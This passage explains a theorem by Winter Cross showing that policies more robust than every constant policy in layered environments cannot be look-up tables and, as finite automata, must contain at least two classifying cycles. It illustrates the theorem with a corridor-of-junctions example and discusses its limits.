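None of these theorems excludes a large enough table. Winter Cross, a mathematician who works with Dovetail, set out to exclude tables by their behaviour alone, with no limit on description length. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* uses an environment that grows in layers. Each size contains all the states and transitions of the previous size, and also all its goals. A policy's performance at size $m$ is the sum of its success probabilities over $I_m$, the set of all pairs of a goal $g$ and a starting state $s_0$ at that size:

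$$\text{perf}_m(\pi)=\sum_{(g,s_0)\in I_m}P(\text{success}\mid\pi,g,s_0)$$

Robustness is how fast this sum grows with $m$. A score at any one size isn't enough to measure it, because for every finite environment, some finite table comes arbitrarily close to the optimum.

The table compares three policies in a hypothetical corridor of junctions. Layer $m$ adds a starting point $m$ junctions from the end, and one goal for each possible list of $m$ left and right turns. The first policy always turns left, the second uses a look-up table for the first five layers and otherwise turns left, and the third follows any list it receives.

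| Size | Always left | Look-up table | Follows the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 62 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 67 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 20 | 77 | 2,097,150 |

The look-up table has a perfect score at size 5. Beyond that size, it gains one point per layer, for the list of only left turns, just as the constant policy does.

Cross proves that this happens to every look-up table. A finite table mentions only finitely many pairs of goal and starting state. For any other pair, the table has no row that applies at any point in the trajectory, because the goal and the starting state are part of every input. The policy then takes its default action throughout, exactly as a constant policy would. If the table mentions $c$ pairs and its default action is $d$, then

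$$\text{perf}_m(\text{table})\ \le\ c+\text{perf}_m(\text{always } d)$$

at every size. A policy that is more robust than every constant policy therefore can't be a look-up table.

The inequality supports a slightly stronger conclusion than the one about growth rates. Suppose each layer instead adds one goal that needs a left turn and one that needs a right turn. A perfect policy then scores $2m$ and each constant policy scores $m$. Both scores grow in proportion to $m$, so the perfect policy doesn't count as more robust. But it still can't be a table, because its lead over each constant policy grows without limit, while a table's lead over its own default is at most $c$.

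### From robustness to loops

To draw conclusions about a policy's internal structure, Cross assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves from state to state as it reads. Each internal state has an action attached, and the machine outputs the action of the state in which it stops. The input string encodes the goal, the starting state and the history so far.

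If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, the remaining inputs would form a finite list, and the policy would be a look-up table with that action as its default. So in a policy more robust than every constant policy, at least two actions each have infinitely many inputs leading to them. For each of these actions, some inputs must be longer than the machine's number of internal states, so the machine must revisit a state while processing them. It can therefore repeat a loop any number of times before it outputs that action. Cross calls these loops classifying cycles and concludes that the policy has at least two distinct ones.

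"Distinct" classifying cycles may not be separate loops. A machine can turn left after inputs of even length and right after inputs of odd length using two internal states and a single loop between them. It has two classifying cycles only in the sense that the same loop passes through states with different actions. The post includes a loop of more than one state among the possible forms.

For the corridor, suppose the input is the list of turns, with a tick against each turn that the policy has already made. A machine with three internal states can then get a perfect score at every size. It stays in its first state while it reads ticked turns. At the first turn without a tick, it moves to a "left" state or a "right" state and stays there until the list ends. The "left" and "right" states each loop back to themselves, and these loops are the two cycles that the theorem requires.

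This machine is about as far from an agent as the wall-follower. It has no model of the corridor, predicts nothing and compares no outcomes. Whoever encodes the input also uses the ticks to keep track of how far the policy has got, which leaves the machine much less to do. The theorem permits any encoding that gives different inputs different strings. Cross says that the cycles are a long way from agent structure, and describes them as a sign that the policy uses some pattern shared by many inputs instead of treating each one separately.

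If some constant action does well in every layer, there may be no policy more robust than that action, and the result then implies nothing about any policy's structure. A similar theorem holds for pushdown automata, whose memory is an unlimited stack. Cross suggests extending the theorem to Turing machines and looking for assumptions about the environment that would force a policy to have a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

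One could use the goals of Richens and colleagues in an environment that grows. A policy that kept succeeding at longer and longer choices between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" in each new layer would have to carry information about that layer's transition probabilities. If its lead over every constant policy also grew without limit, it couldn't be a finite table. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, so it could keep succeeding in this way only if the new layers followed a pattern it could exploit or the input supplied the missing information. Even then, the proof wouldn't show whether the policy planned ahead or had values of its own.
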